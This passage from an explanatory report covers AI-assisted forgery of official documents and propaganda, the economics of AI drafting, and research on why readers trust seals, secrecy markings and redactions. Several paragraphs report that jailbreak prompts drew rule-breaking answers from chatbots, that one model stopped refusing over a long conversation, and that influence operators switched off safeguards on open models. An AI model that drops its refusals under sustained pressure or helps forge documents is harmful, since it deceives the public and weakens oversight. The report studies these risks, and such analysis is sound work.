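Results from the other tasks looked more plausible at first glance but failed under inspection. When models placed a template in a photo, they bent letters, smoothed away fine security patterns and sometimes made the card the wrong size. Models that replaced a portrait also changed parts of the card they weren't meant to edit. Portraits that should have looked laser-engraved looked like greyscale digital photos. Added text often had the wrong font, size or colour, and genuine words nearby sometimes turned into nonsense.

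Vinogradov concludes that these models can copy the general look of an identity document but not the traces of how someone manufactured it. They are therefore a limited threat to checks that examine texture and materials. But a blurred or compressed picture hides the details an examiner needs. Some verification services also seem to check only the general look, since people have already got past them with manipulated documents.

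This qualitative study by one author reported no success rates and made no blind comparison with genuine documents, so it cannot show how often such a forgery would fool a working examiner. It also mixed recent models with much older ones, such as Stable Diffusion 2. Still, evidence from the criminal market is consistent with its findings. Vinogradov looked at public samples from two underground services, OnlyFake and VerifTools, and judged that both relied mainly on fixed templates. OnlyFake advertises "neural networks", but generative AI seems to play a minor part.

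The findings are less reassuring for memos. A forged passport would be missing details such as holograms and special inks, but a genuine memo doesn't have most of those details either. It is ink on ordinary paper, and most readers see only a picture of it.

Legible text is also less of an obstacle than the study might suggest. The fake Homeland Security memo of November 2026 had a full page of it, although one picture is little evidence of how often image models manage this. A forger can also produce clean text with a word processor, as whoever made the Killian memos apparently did in 2004. Copying a letterhead was already easy before AI, so image models have probably changed less about forging official papers than language models have.

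### Refusals and open models

Companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, but tests since Manor's show that this works unevenly. *Beyond Spam Bots*, a report for NATO StratCom COE, tested several models with prompts designed to defeat their safeguards. Of the misinformation prompts, 5.75% got a rule-breaking answer from Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and 17% from OpenAI's GPT-5. Models from other developers did substantially worse. Both named models date from 2025, but Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Claude will tell you how to manipulate an election*, reported that a later Claude model, Opus 4.6, stopped refusing during a long conversation.

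DeepSeek also did badly in an audit by the ratings company NewsGuard. Wang, Sadeghi and Lin (2025), in *Chinese Chatbot Phenom is a Disinformation Machine*, asked the chatbot about Chinese, Russian and Iranian false claims and found that its answers advanced Beijing's position 60% of the time. This bias in its answers is only loosely related to how readily it writes forgeries, since a chatbot could answer such questions accurately and still produce a fake memo on request.

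Developers have trouble deciding whether a model should write fake memos, because novelists, screenwriters and people who train fact-checkers have good reasons to ask for them. A memo becomes a forgery when somebody presents it as genuine, which happens after the model has finished. Blocking every invented memo turns away many harmless users, but if developers allow them, some will be passed off as leaks.

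A company that runs its model as an online service can also watch for misuse and close accounts. Musser estimated how well this would deter a propagandist who uses the model to write social media posts. If the company catches fewer than about 1 in 1,000 outputs, the propagandist hardly notices. If it catches about 4% of them, and the only alternative is to pay human writers, the propagandist does better to give up on the model. (The 95% range for that figure runs from 0.9% to 12%.)

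Musser considered campaigns of millions of posts, but official documents are forged in much smaller numbers. If the company detects 0.1% of forged documents, it has only about a 10% chance of catching someone who produces 100 of them. If it detects 4%, the chance is about 98%. Monitoring can therefore stop a small-scale forger only if it is quite accurate.

Refusals are much less effective when a propagandist can switch to an open-weight model, even a slightly worse one. Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) reported in the *New York Times* story *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* that by September 2026 Iran, China and groups in Israel had used open Chinese models to run networks of fake accounts. In most cases the operators had switched off the safeguards. Refusals probably still deter people who want to make a quick hoax with a popular chatbot, but an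 organised operation can avoid them.

### What drafting costs

Musser's main question in 2023 was when a language model would be cheaper than a paid writer. A simplified version of the answer needs four quantities. Let *h* be the cost of having a person write one item, *r* the cost of having a person review one output from the model, *c* the computing cost of generating it, and *p* the share of outputs that are good enough to use. An operator has to go through 1/*p* outputs, on average, to get one usable item, so:

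**cost of a usable item = (r + c) / p**

A language model saves money when each usable item costs less than a writer would charge for it. Suppose a writer charges $10 an item, review costs $2 per output, generation costs almost nothing and half the outputs are usable. Each usable item then costs about $2 ÷ 0.5 = $4, a saving of 60%. The model would break even if only one output in five were usable.

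Musser used press reports and job advertisements from Russian troll farms, which suggested that workers earned $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and wrote 5 to 25 posts an hour. On average, a human-written post cost about $0.44. Musser assumed that people could review posts two to ten times as fast as they could write them, and ran the calculation with 10,000 random combinations of values. On average, the model broke even when 25% of its outputs were usable, with a 95% range of 12% to 51%. If 75% were usable, an operator would save about two thirds of the writing cost, or $3 million over ten million posts, with a range of $430,000 to $9.4 million.

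The break-even point depends mostly on the speed of review. Musser had to estimate that speed from studies of programmers using AI to write code, which is not much like checking propaganda.

Several of the assumptions now need updating, partly because AI performs more of the tasks involved. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) quotes Senator Mark Warner's warning that AI tools can help foreign operators plan and "identify audiences to target".

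| Assumption | Musser's version, 2023 | Late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of generation, *c* | At most about 2 cents per short post | Still too small to matter |
| Usable share, *p* | Unknown; the worked examples mostly used 70% or more | Probably higher for fluent text, still unknown for documents that must match a real record |
| Review, *r* | A person approves every item | Some campaigns run with little human input, though Frenkel and colleagues call them crude |
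| Alternatives to monitored models | Open models, often somewhat worse | Open models that can run every stage of a campaign |
| Work that AI does | Drafting | Drafting, planning, choosing audiences and running accounts |

The cost of generating text was never much of an obstacle. At the GPT-4 price Musser used, a memo of 1,500 tokens (words or pieces of words) would have cost about nine cents.

Review matters more and is harder for an official document than for a social media post. Almost anyone can see whether a tweet makes sense, but only someone who knows the CIA would notice that a memo gets a directorate's name wrong. Suppose a skilled forger charges $100 for a memo, an expert charges $40 to review each draft from a language model, and half the drafts are usable. Each usable memo then costs $80, a saving of only 20%. An operator who skips the review pays almost nothing, but the errors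 remain. Many will probably skip it, since crude documents have sometimes been good enough.

Drafting is also only part of an operation's budget. Musser notes that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more than writing for it. Suppose drafting takes 20% of the budget. A 70% saving on drafting then cuts the total by 0.2 × 0.7 = 14%, which lets the operator produce about 1.16 times as much for the same money. Even free drafting would save only 20%, far too little to fund the jump from 10 forgeries to 1,000 that would multiply the expected effect a hundredfold.

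That limit does not apply to everyone. A lone hoaxer who posts a fake memo from a personal account spends almost nothing except on making it, and so saves nearly the full 70%. An organised operation can also save on work other than making the document. In the campaigns that Frenkel and colleagues describe, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) opened the fake accounts and coordinated their messages. If AI also halved the other 80% of the budget, the total saving would be 14% + 40% = 54%.

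Propagandists do not always choose the cheapest option, however. Musser points out that a government department that gains status from having many staff has little reason to replace them. Deepfakes (AI-made fake images and videos of people) remained a minor part of Russian operations for years after the technology existed. Musser suspects that propagandists care more about ease of use than capability, and by that standard chatbots are very attractive.

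### A propaganda site before and after AI

DC Weekly was a Russian influence operation's website that posed as an American news outlet. Its operators started using AI partway through its life, which allows a direct comparison of its articles before and after the change. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) analysed 22,889 articles posted between April and November 2023. They had collected the site's posts before the BBC and researchers at Clemson University exposed it that December.

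The change came on 20 September 2023. Before then, the operators copied articles almost word for word, mostly from the American partisan site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. From that day the wording was new, although many articles had the same facts, quotations and pictures as stories published elsewhere the same day. One of the first new articles included a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

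Daily output rose to about 2.4 times its earlier level. The site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues used the busier months before the slowdown as their baseline to avoid exaggerating the rise. They could not rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time.

AI probably contributed to this rise by giving the operators more usable material. Before the switch, they needed English articles that already had the slant they wanted. Afterwards, they could have the model rewrite a Fox News story or a report from Russian state media. They also had a model score articles for importance, presumably to help choose which to use. The cost formula doesn't include benefits like these. Cheaper writing is a poor explanation for the rise, because copying an article costs almost nothing.

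The evidence that AI broadened the site's topics is less clear. Wack and colleagues scored each article on how evenly it covered 28 topics, and the average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. But this average mainly shows that each article mixed more topics, which could happen even if the articles were all alike. The wider range of sources is better evidence. The site also wrote more about guns and crime after the switch, even after the researchers accounted for its coverage of Ukraine and of Israel, which Hamas attacked that October.

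To test persuasion, the researchers showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten after. Participants rated how far they agreed with the article's main claim and how credible they found the website. Articles from both periods substantially increased agreement. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but neither this difference nor the difference in credibility was statistically significant. A survey of this size could miss a small loss of quality. Still, the AI articles did about as well as those by human partisan writers, which is a reasonable standard for propaganda.

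None of these articles was a forged official document. Wack and colleagues think the AI-written news served mainly as a backdrop for more than a dozen invented stories that the operators wanted to spread. One of these claimed that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media. AI can therefore help a forger make the site that publishes a forgery more convincing, as well as improve the forgery itself. A fake memo looks more believable on a busy news site than on a newly opened account.

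### Whether supply was the bottleneck

All of this matters less if forgers never lacked material. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown because false material was already plentiful. Most people saw little of it, and a small minority who wanted it consumed most of it. Extra supply mainly competes for the same limited attention. Better quality also adds little, because people who spread falsehoods could already have made them more convincing with existing tools, and often had no need to.

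The history of forgery strongly supports this argument. Secondary Infektion produced more than 250 suspected forgeries, and almost no one read them. Recent operators have also had to work on distribution. Those described in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (2026) used invented journalists and a fake think tank to spread their messages. Two Six Technologies, a US contractor, analyzed accounts on X from 2024 to 2026 in *More Sophistication, Less Slop*. It found that Russia and China were making accounts behave more like people, adding images and translating posts for new audiences, rather than flooding the platform with AI text.

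Cheap drafting changes who can make forgeries and whom they can target. At its height, Russia's Internet Research Agency had 400 people producing almost 1,000 items a week in its campaign around the 2016 American election, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*. Few organisations could pay for that. Researchers predicted in January 2023 that generative AI would bring in more actors and more outsourcing, according to Graphika's *Cheap Tricks*. There are signs of this in leaked documents reported in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), in which GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company, appeared to be using generative AI for influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

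Language models make it worthwhile to forge documents aimed at local audiences. One person with a chatbot can produce a fake advisory from Mississippi's governor about trail rides and bonfires in minutes, while no intelligence service would pay a team to forge one. Local forgeries aren't wholly new, since someone forged a mask notice in the same governor's name in 2020. AI probably makes them more common, but nobody has reliable counts from before and after chatbots became available. A small community may also have no local newspaper to check them.

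The language argument is strongest for forgers targeting a country whose language they don't speak, and weaker where models have little text to learn from. In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) examine Mali and Ethiopia and expect gaps in African-language training data to affect both attackers and defenders. A shortage of Amharic text, for example, would make models worse at writing forgeries and detectors worse at catching them. They add that, as of October 2026, there was still no clear evidence of fully autonomous "AI swarms" running influence operations at scale. This is compatible with the *New York Times* report from the month before, which described hundreds of agents but also crude campaigns with some human involvement.

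The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Simon, Altay and Mercier are mostly concerned with how much misinformation people consume, and one more forgery about a well-covered national election probably changes that very little. Their critics are concerned with places and groups that used to attract few forgers, where a limited supply of forgeries may have been what kept misinformation down. New forgers still need others to spread their forgeries, though, and a language model does not make a newspaper or a minister more willing to believe them.

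Renée DiResta, who studies online manipulation, also distinguishes producing propaganda from persuading people with it in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (October 2026). She accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but leaves open whether these campaigns change public opinion. Her examples show how widely propagandists now use the tools. Iranian state propagandists used Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns, and a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used it to produce articles in bulk. AI companies can see this kind of use directly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) assesses what AI adds to an operation in terms of speed, scale and depth, none of which measures whether anyone's beliefs changed.

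Changes in belief may also be the wrong measure of a forgery's effect. Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill, two of the researchers behind the DC Weekly study, have since tracked false stories about Zelensky from social media into Google searches. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Jackson and Hendrix (2026) introduce this work by observing that Russian operations now mostly try to change what people talk about, and rarely what they believe. A forged memo can change what people talk about even if most readers doubt it.

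## Why readers trust a document that looks official

Most people who see a picture of a government memo cannot check what it says. They don't have the agency's files or know the official who is named at the bottom, and they may look at the picture for only a few seconds. So they judge its reliability by credibility cues, which are surface features such as a seal, a letterhead or a classification marking. This is usually sensible, since most letters on a court's letterhead do come from the court, but a forger can exploit the habit by copying the cues.

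The effect of any single cue is less clear. Researchers have directly tested secrecy labels and redaction boxes, but apparently not letterheads or seals, and some well-known findings about how appearance persuades readers have failed to replicate.

### Noticing a cue and interpreting it

The experimental psychologist B.J. Fogg divided the process into two steps. According to Fogg, in *Prominence-Interpretation Theory*, a reader must first notice a feature and then decide whether it counts for or against the source. Fogg was writing about websites, and expressed the idea as a multiplication:

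**prominence × interpretation = credibility impact**

Prominence is the chance that a reader notices a feature of a document, and interpretation is how good or bad the reader judges that feature to be. Readers notice and judge one feature after another until they are satisfied or run out of time or skill. A feature that nobody notices has no effect, even if it would have discredited the document.

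A forged document can convince the public and still fail immediately with specialists. Suppose that 90% of ordinary readers notice the seal on a forged CIA memo, and that it raises their confidence in the memo by 5 percentage points. The memo also gets a directorate's name wrong, as DeepSeek's did, but only 2% of readers notice this, and their confidence falls by 60 points. On average, the seal adds 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 points and the mistake removes 0.02 × 60 = 1.2, for a net gain of 3.3 points. If 80% of CIA historians notice the mistake, it lowers their confidence by an average of 0.8 × 60 = 48 points.

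Fogg thought that people's motivation and ability to scrutinise a page probably had the strongest influence on what they noticed. An earlier experiment found that typing errors damaged a web page's credibility more when the information was more critical to readers. Fogg thought these readers noticed more errors because they paid closer attention, though they might also have judged each error more harshly. Being motivated to scrutinise a document is different from being motivated to believe it. The CBS team that aired the Killian memos cared a great deal about them, but wanted them to be genuine.

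*The MAIN Model* (Sundar, 2008) gives a fuller account of the second step. It proposes that a cue brings to mind a heuristic, a rule of thumb that the reader already holds, such as "experts' statements can be trusted" or "length implies strength". Readers are likely to use a rule when the cue is in their mind at the moment of judgement, the rule comes to mind easily, and the rule fits the question. An intelligence agency's letterhead meets all three conditions on a memo about missile numbers, but fails the last one on a cake recipe.

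MAIN stands for four features of digital media that supply cues: modality (such as text, sound or pictures), agency (who or what appears to be the source), interactivity and navigability. Most of the cues on a forged memo concern agency, because they suggest who issued it. Posting the memo as a picture adds a modality cue. Project Information Literacy describes a "realism heuristic", the rule that seeing is believing, which leads people to trust video more than text. Readers may apply a similar rule to a picture of a page, although the picture doesn't prove that the memo is genuine. The QR code on the fake Mississippi advisory was an interactive feature and may have reassured people who never scanned it.

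Sundar points out that a heuristic can steer careful reading as well as careless reading. Someone who trusts a letterhead may study the memo closely to work out what it implies, but never consider whether it is genuine.

Fogg's and Sundar's theories help explain why a particular forgery succeeded or failed, but neither predicts how strongly a cue will affect readers, which only experiments can measure. Both theories allow the same feature to make a document more credible to one reader and less credible to another, so they can fit almost any result after the fact.

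### What people mention when they judge a website

The best-known evidence that appearance matters comes from *How Do People Evaluate a Web Site's Credibility?* (Fogg, Soohoo and colleagues, 2002). The researchers asked 2,684 people to assess two live websites each, from a pool of 100 sites on subjects such as health, news and finance. They then sorted the 2,440 comments that participants wrote about the sites' credibility, placing a comment under several headings where needed.

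| What the comment mentioned | Share of comments |
| --- | --- |
| Design look, including layout, typography and colours | 46.1% |
| How the site organised its information | 28.5% |
| Focus of the information | 25.1% |
| Accuracy of the information | 14.3% |
| Name recognition and reputation | 14.1% |
| Writing tone | 9.0% |
| Identity of the site's operator | 8.8% |
| Privacy policy | Under 1% |

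People assessing websites mentioned design more than three times as often as accuracy, and more than five times as often as who ran the site. Design came up most for finance sites (54.6%) and less for news sites (39.6%). In a parallel study, 15 health and finance experts assessed sites in their own fields and cared much less about appearance than about the quality of the information.

These figures do not show that design decides what people believe, though people often read them that way. Fogg and colleagues counted what people wrote, and did not test whether changing a site's design changed its credibility. Some people may have written about design because it is easy to describe. The sites were also not forgeries, so nobody had to tell a genuine site from an imitation.

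The study does show that people don't check websites the way they say they do. In a poll of 1,500 American internet users earlier that year, people called features such as a privacy policy vital. People in the study, who visited real sites, almost never mentioned one. Fogg's explanation is that people in the poll only had to interpret a privacy policy, while people in the study also had to notice it. Similarly, people who say they would check a leaked memo's source may not think to do so when one appears on their phone.

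Experts use shortcuts too. According to a review of earlier research in *Information-making-related information needs and the credibility of information*, experts are better than other people at telling relevant information from irrelevant. But they are also more likely to reject true information as false, while non-experts tend to accept false information as true. An agency's specialists might therefore dismiss a genuine leak because of an odd stamp that a general reader would not notice.

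### The secrecy heuristic

Forgers usually present a fake intelligence assessment as having been secret, which may make its contents more convincing. In *The Secrecy Heuristic* (2013), University of Colorado psychologists Travers, Van Boven and Judd ran three experiments to test whether people judge information to be better because it is secret.

In the first experiment, 97 Americans recruited online played State Department advisers and decided whether the United States should support four foreign politicians. They received one favourable and one damaging fact about each politician. The researchers told some participants that the damaging facts were classified and the favourable ones public, and told others the reverse. Support averaged 2.53 on a five-point scale when the damaging fact was described as classified and 3.01 when the favourable fact was, according to *how secrecy can distort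 data* (2013), a press account of the research.

In the second experiment in *Do Intel Analysts Believe Info Is Good Just Because It's Secret?* (Richey, 2013), 56 students read two real policy papers from the 1990s about a sale of military aircraft from Belarus to Peru. One came from the State Department and the other from the National Security Council, which advises the president, and they argued different sides. Each student saw a "declassified" stamp on only one of the papers, indicating that it had once been secret. On an 11-point quality scale, papers that students thought had been secret averaged 7.46 and the others 6.93, a difference Richey reports as statistically significant at the 5% level.

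The press account gives a larger gap for the National Security Council paper, 8 with the stamp and 6.89 without. If both sets of figures are right and the groups were equal in size, the State Department paper must have averaged about 6.92 with the stamp and 6.97 without it, which is almost no difference. Perhaps students gave secrecy more weight when it came from the National Security Council, but with only 28 students in each group, the pattern could easily be chance.

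The third experiment used a real 1978 National Security Council memo about selling fighter jets to Taiwan. The researchers told some participants that the memo had been secret and others that it had always been public. *Secret Information Is More Trusted* (Schneier, 2013) quotes their New York Times article, which reported that people who thought the memo had been secret found it more useful, important and accurate. These people also considered the Council's decisions wiser.

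The preference for secret papers may be reasonable. Dick Heuer, replying to Richey, objected that nobody had shown secret information to be less accurate than public information. Commenters on Schneier's post suggested it might be more accurate, because officials may write more frankly when they don't expect the public to read their words, and because a secret paper can draw on all the sources that a public one can, plus others. Participants who knew nothing about Belarusian aircraft had little besides a paper's secrecy to judge it by.

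Trusting secret assessments more than public ones may be sound when the papers are genuine, but it can fail badly when they are unverified. Suppose that genuine secret assessments are right 80% of the time, genuine public ones 70%, and forgeries 10%. Suppose also that a reader gives a supposed leak a 60% chance of being genuine. The chance that its main claim is true is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 52%, well below the 70% for a public report. The reader would have to be about 86% sure that the leak was genuine before it deserved more trust than the public report.

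Participants in the experiments by Travers and colleagues had no reason to doubt that the documents were genuine, because the researchers had supplied them. The experiments therefore suggest that a "secret" label adds weight to a document people already accept, but not that it persuades anyone to accept a forgery. Secrecy may also have added weight to the diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks published. The Dish's *Our Secret Bias* (2013) describes how people who normally doubted American officials believed those officials' private messages without question. However, the cables were genuine, and a frank private message may well deserve more belief than a press release.

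Professional analysts seem less influenced by secrecy. Mandel, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy*, gave intelligence analysts descriptions of information that varied in source reliability, credibility and classification. In two experiments, with 25 and 27 analysts, classification did not significantly affect how likely they thought the information was to be accurate. The samples were small, and the analysts had less need to rely on classification because they also had explicit ratings of reliability and credibility, which someone scrolling past a leaked memo does not have.

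### Black boxes on a page

Redactions, the black boxes that agencies put over sensitive passages, are another mark of an official document, and they are easy to draw. *Classified or Coverup?* (Nyhan, Dickinson and colleagues, 2021) tested them on 2,524 Americans recruited online, using the 1996 crash of TWA Flight 800. Official investigators blamed an explosion in the fuel tank, but some people believe that a US Navy missile hit the plane and that the government hid it.

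Everyone read a short article describing both accounts. Two groups then read three government documents supporting the official one. The researchers had added black boxes over blank space in one group's copies, so both groups saw the same words. A control group read old recipes instead. All participants then rated five statements about the crash, and the researchers combined the answers into a six-point scale on which higher numbers meant stronger belief in the conspiracy.

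| Group | Average conspiracy belief | Share above the midpoint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recipes | 2.60 | 26% |
| Documents without boxes | 2.32 | 18% |
| Documents with boxes | 2.52 | 24% |

The boxes raised conspiracy belief by 0.15 standard deviations compared with the plain documents. People who saw the boxes did not differ significantly from people who read recipes, so the boxes cancelled most of the documents' reassuring effect. Both groups that read documents spent nearly five minutes on them, so the boxes didn't simply make people stop reading. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the effect was no larger among people already inclined to believe in conspiracies.

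Nyhan and colleagues then ran a second experiment, in which a note explained that the redactions protected aviation safety and national security. The redactions again raised belief in a conspiracy, but this time even the redacted documents lowered it compared with the recipes.

The study by Nyhan and colleagues is some of the best available evidence that the look of a government document changes what people believe. The researchers held the text constant, used a large sample, registered their main prediction in advance and repeated the result. The redaction boxes made readers suspect that the government was hiding something, so they gave less weight to what it said. A forger who invents a memo about a cover-up would probably benefit from that suspicion, while one who forges a reassuring statement would probably be better off leaving the boxes out. Neither case has been tested, because all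 the text in the study was real.

### Authority in a fraudulent email

Phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to obtain passwords or other access, offers evidence of how people respond to messages that look official. In 2004 Aaron Ferguson, an instructor at the US Military Academy at West Point, posed as an invented colonel and emailed about 500 cadets, telling them to click a link about their grades. He reported in *Fostering E-Mail Security Awareness* (2005) that about 80% clicked. The cadets could have found out that no colonel of that name worked there.

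Ferguson's security exercise had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many cadets would have clicked on the same message from a civilian clerk. Cadets also learn to obey colonels and worry about their grades. *Exploring susceptibility to phishing in the workplace* (2018), by Emma Williams, Joanne Hinds and Adam Joinson, used broader data from nine simulated phishing emails that an organisation had sent to about 62,000 employees. It found that people were more likely to click when the email contained authority cues. But the emails also differed in many other ways, so the authority cues may not account for the whole difference.

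A personal connection can persuade readers more than an institution's name. For *Social Phishing* (2007), Tom Jagatic and colleagues at Indiana University sent students emails asking them to log in to a website. When the email appeared to come from a friend, 72% entered their university password, compared with 16% when it came from a stranger with a university address. Someone who receives a forged memo from a friend may likewise rely more on the friend than on the letterhead.

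### Effects that shrank on replication

Other reported effects of appearance have shrunk when retested. David McCabe and Alan Castel reported in *Seeing is believing* (2008) that students rated the reasoning in articles about brain research more highly when the articles had a picture of a brain than when they had a bar chart or no picture. Robert Michael and colleagues repeated the work in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (2013), with ten experiments and nearly 2,000 people. When they combined their results with the original data, the picture raised agreement by only about 0.07 of a point on a four-point scale.

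Studies disagree on whether adding a graph makes a text more persuasive. In one experiment in *Blinded with science* (2016), Aner Tal and Brian Wansink showed about 60 people a description of a new drug. Among those who also saw a simple graph that added no information, 97% believed the drug worked, compared with 68% of those who saw only the text. Pierre Dragicevic and Yvonne Jansen ran four replications with 623 people for *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?* (2018) and found that text with a graph was no more persuasive than text alone, and was sometimes less so.

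The original studies do not disprove the secrecy heuristic, but they are a reason for caution, because Travers and colleagues also used small samples. With 28 people in each of two groups, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is about three quarters of a standard deviation or larger. A study of that size will usually miss a much smaller effect, and will exaggerate it when it does detect it. Detecting an effect of 0.15 standard deviations, like that of the redaction boxes, takes about 700 people in each group, and Nyhan and colleagues had more than 800.

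There is also reason to expect secrecy labels to influence readers more reliably than brain pictures do. A genuine classification marking or letterhead is some evidence of where a paper came from and who was meant to read it, whereas a picture of a brain is no evidence that an article's argument is sound.

Information about the source can have little effect on whether readers believe a claim. Nicholas Dias, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested headlines on nearly 7,000 Americans for *Emphasizing publishers does not effectively reduce susceptibility to misinformation on social media* (2020). Making the publisher's name more visible barely changed how accurate people thought the headlines were. One explanation is that the name often added nothing, since headlines from unreliable publishers already sounded implausible. A forger puts a trusted name above a false story, so the name may matter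 more on a forged memo, though it probably still won't make readers believe a story they find absurd.

### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have varied the letterhead or seal on an otherwise identical government document and measured whether people thought it was genuine. The studies of redaction and the "declassified" stamp come closest, but participants in both had no reason to suspect a forgery.

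A suitable experiment would use perhaps 20 short memos, half genuine and half invented, on subjects most people know little about. Each memo would exist in four versions: plain text, text with a letterhead and seal, text with a "SECRET" marking, and text with all three. Each participant would see several memos in randomly chosen versions, presented as pictures someone posted online. The researchers would not say where the pictures came from until the end.

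A test of whether a cue such as a seal misleads readers needs genuine memos as well as forged ones, because the cue can make readers more trusting without making them worse at telling the two apart. Suppose a seal raises the share of readers who accept a genuine memo from 60% to 70%, and the share who accept a forged one from 40% to 50%. The gap is still 20 percentage points, so readers distinguish the memos as well as before. If the seal raises only the share who accept the forged memo, it has made readers worse at telling them apart.

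If each person judged one memo, about 1,400 people would be enough to detect an effect of 0.15 standard deviations from either the letterhead or the "SECRET" marking, because half of them would see each cue and half would not. Detecting a difference of the same size between how much the marking helps with a letterhead and without one would take about four times as many people. The researchers should also repeat the test with some participants free to search the web, as people can in real life.

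### Believing, agreeing and acting

Such an experiment would need separate questions about reactions that research on persuasion often treats as one. A reader can think a memo is genuine and still doubt what it says, as with the FBI memo about four-foot-tall crewmen. A reader can also accept a memo's facts without changing their view of a policy, or change their view without acting on it.

Research on AI-written propaganda mostly measures whether readers agree with its claims. In one of the first large experiments, *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024), Josh Goldstein and colleagues took six articles from covert campaigns linked to Russia or Iran and had GPT-3, a model released in 2020, write new articles making the same points. They surveyed 8,221 Americans. About 24% agreed with an article's main claim without having read it, compared with 47% of those who had read the original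 propaganda and 44% of those who had read GPT-3's version. When a person edited the instructions to the model or discarded its weaker articles, the gap between GPT-3's articles and the originals disappeared.

GPT-3 is now several generations old, so the result is a minimum for how persuasively a model can write. In a later survey, Wack and colleagues also found that AI-written articles from DC Weekly were about as persuasive as the human-written ones they replaced. Neither team put the articles on official letterhead. The text alone raised agreement by about 20 percentage points, while black boxes on a page changed the share of conspiracy believers by six points. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the first comes from comparing an article with no article and the second from comparing two versions of the same documents. Still, they suggest that forgers gain more from what a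 document says than from how it looks. Goldstein and colleagues questioned people immediately after they had read the articles, and the effect may not have lasted.

Labels that name an expert source have had surprisingly little effect in some recent work. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written policy arguments. Some saw a label saying that an expert AI model had written the argument, others saw one saying that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. The arguments moved people's views by nearly 10 percentage points on average. Almost 95% of the people who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on their views, how accurate they thought the argument was, or whether they meant to share it.

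This fits poorly with a simple version of the expertise heuristic, but it may not apply to forged documents. A reader can judge an argument for a policy without knowing who wrote it, but a memo reporting that a minister took a bribe contains almost no argument, so the reader has to rely on the source. The source's apparent authority should therefore matter most when a document consists of factual claims that outsiders cannot check.

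People are not especially gullible about news in general. *How do we assess news credibility?* (Fiedorek, 2025) describes a meta-analysis by Jan Pfänder and Sacha Altay that combined 67 experiments with nearly 200,000 participants in 40 countries. They found that excessive scepticism was a bigger problem than gullibility. Readers may therefore start out doubting an agency's true documents as well as forged ones.

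Attitudes can also shift when nobody can identify the source. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) uses two survey experiments to examine how people respond when unnamed officials selectively reveal foreign-policy secrets. It argues that such disclosures can raise public support for military force by leading people to infer that the policy will succeed. If so, a forged leak might win support for a policy even among people who don't know which office supposedly issued it.

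People sometimes act on a document that they don't believe is genuine. Suppose that the organiser of a trail ride in Mississippi sees the fake advisory from the governor. Cancelling would cost $500, and the organiser thinks that ignoring a genuine order would bring a $5,000 fine. Calling the state to check would cost less than either mistake. Without that check, it makes sense to cancel if there is more than a 10% chance that the advisory is genuine, because 0.1 × $5,000 = $500. A survey would count this organiser as not believing the forgery, even though the ride was cancelled.

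A reader may fully believe a forged assessment about a distant war and do nothing, because nothing they could do would affect the war. A forger who wants the reader to act may therefore do better with a document that asks for something small and urgent than with one that makes an astonishing claim.

### Leaving the page

An ordinary reader's most useful defence is to spend less time on the document itself. *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise* (2019), by Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew, compared how 10 historians, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford students judged unfamiliar websites with live internet access.

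One task used pages from two medical organisations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics is the main professional body for American children's doctors. The American College of Pediatricians is a much smaller group that broke away in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. All the fact-checkers judged the Academy's page more reliable. The historians were divided, and most of the students preferred the College's page.

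Historians and students mostly read vertically, working their way down the page without leaving it. They were impressed by features the site's owner controlled, including its logo, layout and list of references. The fact-checkers read laterally, leaving the page almost immediately and opening new tabs to check other sources on the organisation. They read less of the page than the others and reached better conclusions faster.

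The historians had difficulty even though they judge documents for a living. In an archive, a historian usually knows where a paper came from before reading it, because an archivist has recorded who produced it and how it got there. A stranger's post on X comes with no such record, and close reading of the text cannot replace it.

The study was small, and its fact-checkers were using a method they practise every day, but other people can learn it. In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (2022), Wineburg and colleagues reported that high-school students in one school district who took six lessons in the method improved more at judging online sources than students who had ordinary classes.

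Lateral reading works best on a forgery that readers can trace to its source, such as the Burnham letter about veterans, which led back to an apparent satire account. It helps less with a supposed leak like the iPhone memo, because anyone who searched for that memo before the fact-checkers published would probably have found only other people repeating it.

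## How forged documents reach the public and institutions

A forger can look for someone to publish a forged document, send it directly to an institution that might act on it, or post it on social media. The choice largely determines who can check it. An editor can ask questions before publishing, and people online can share what they find, but a school secretary who receives a forged order by email may be the only person who looks at it.

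### Operation Dark Clark

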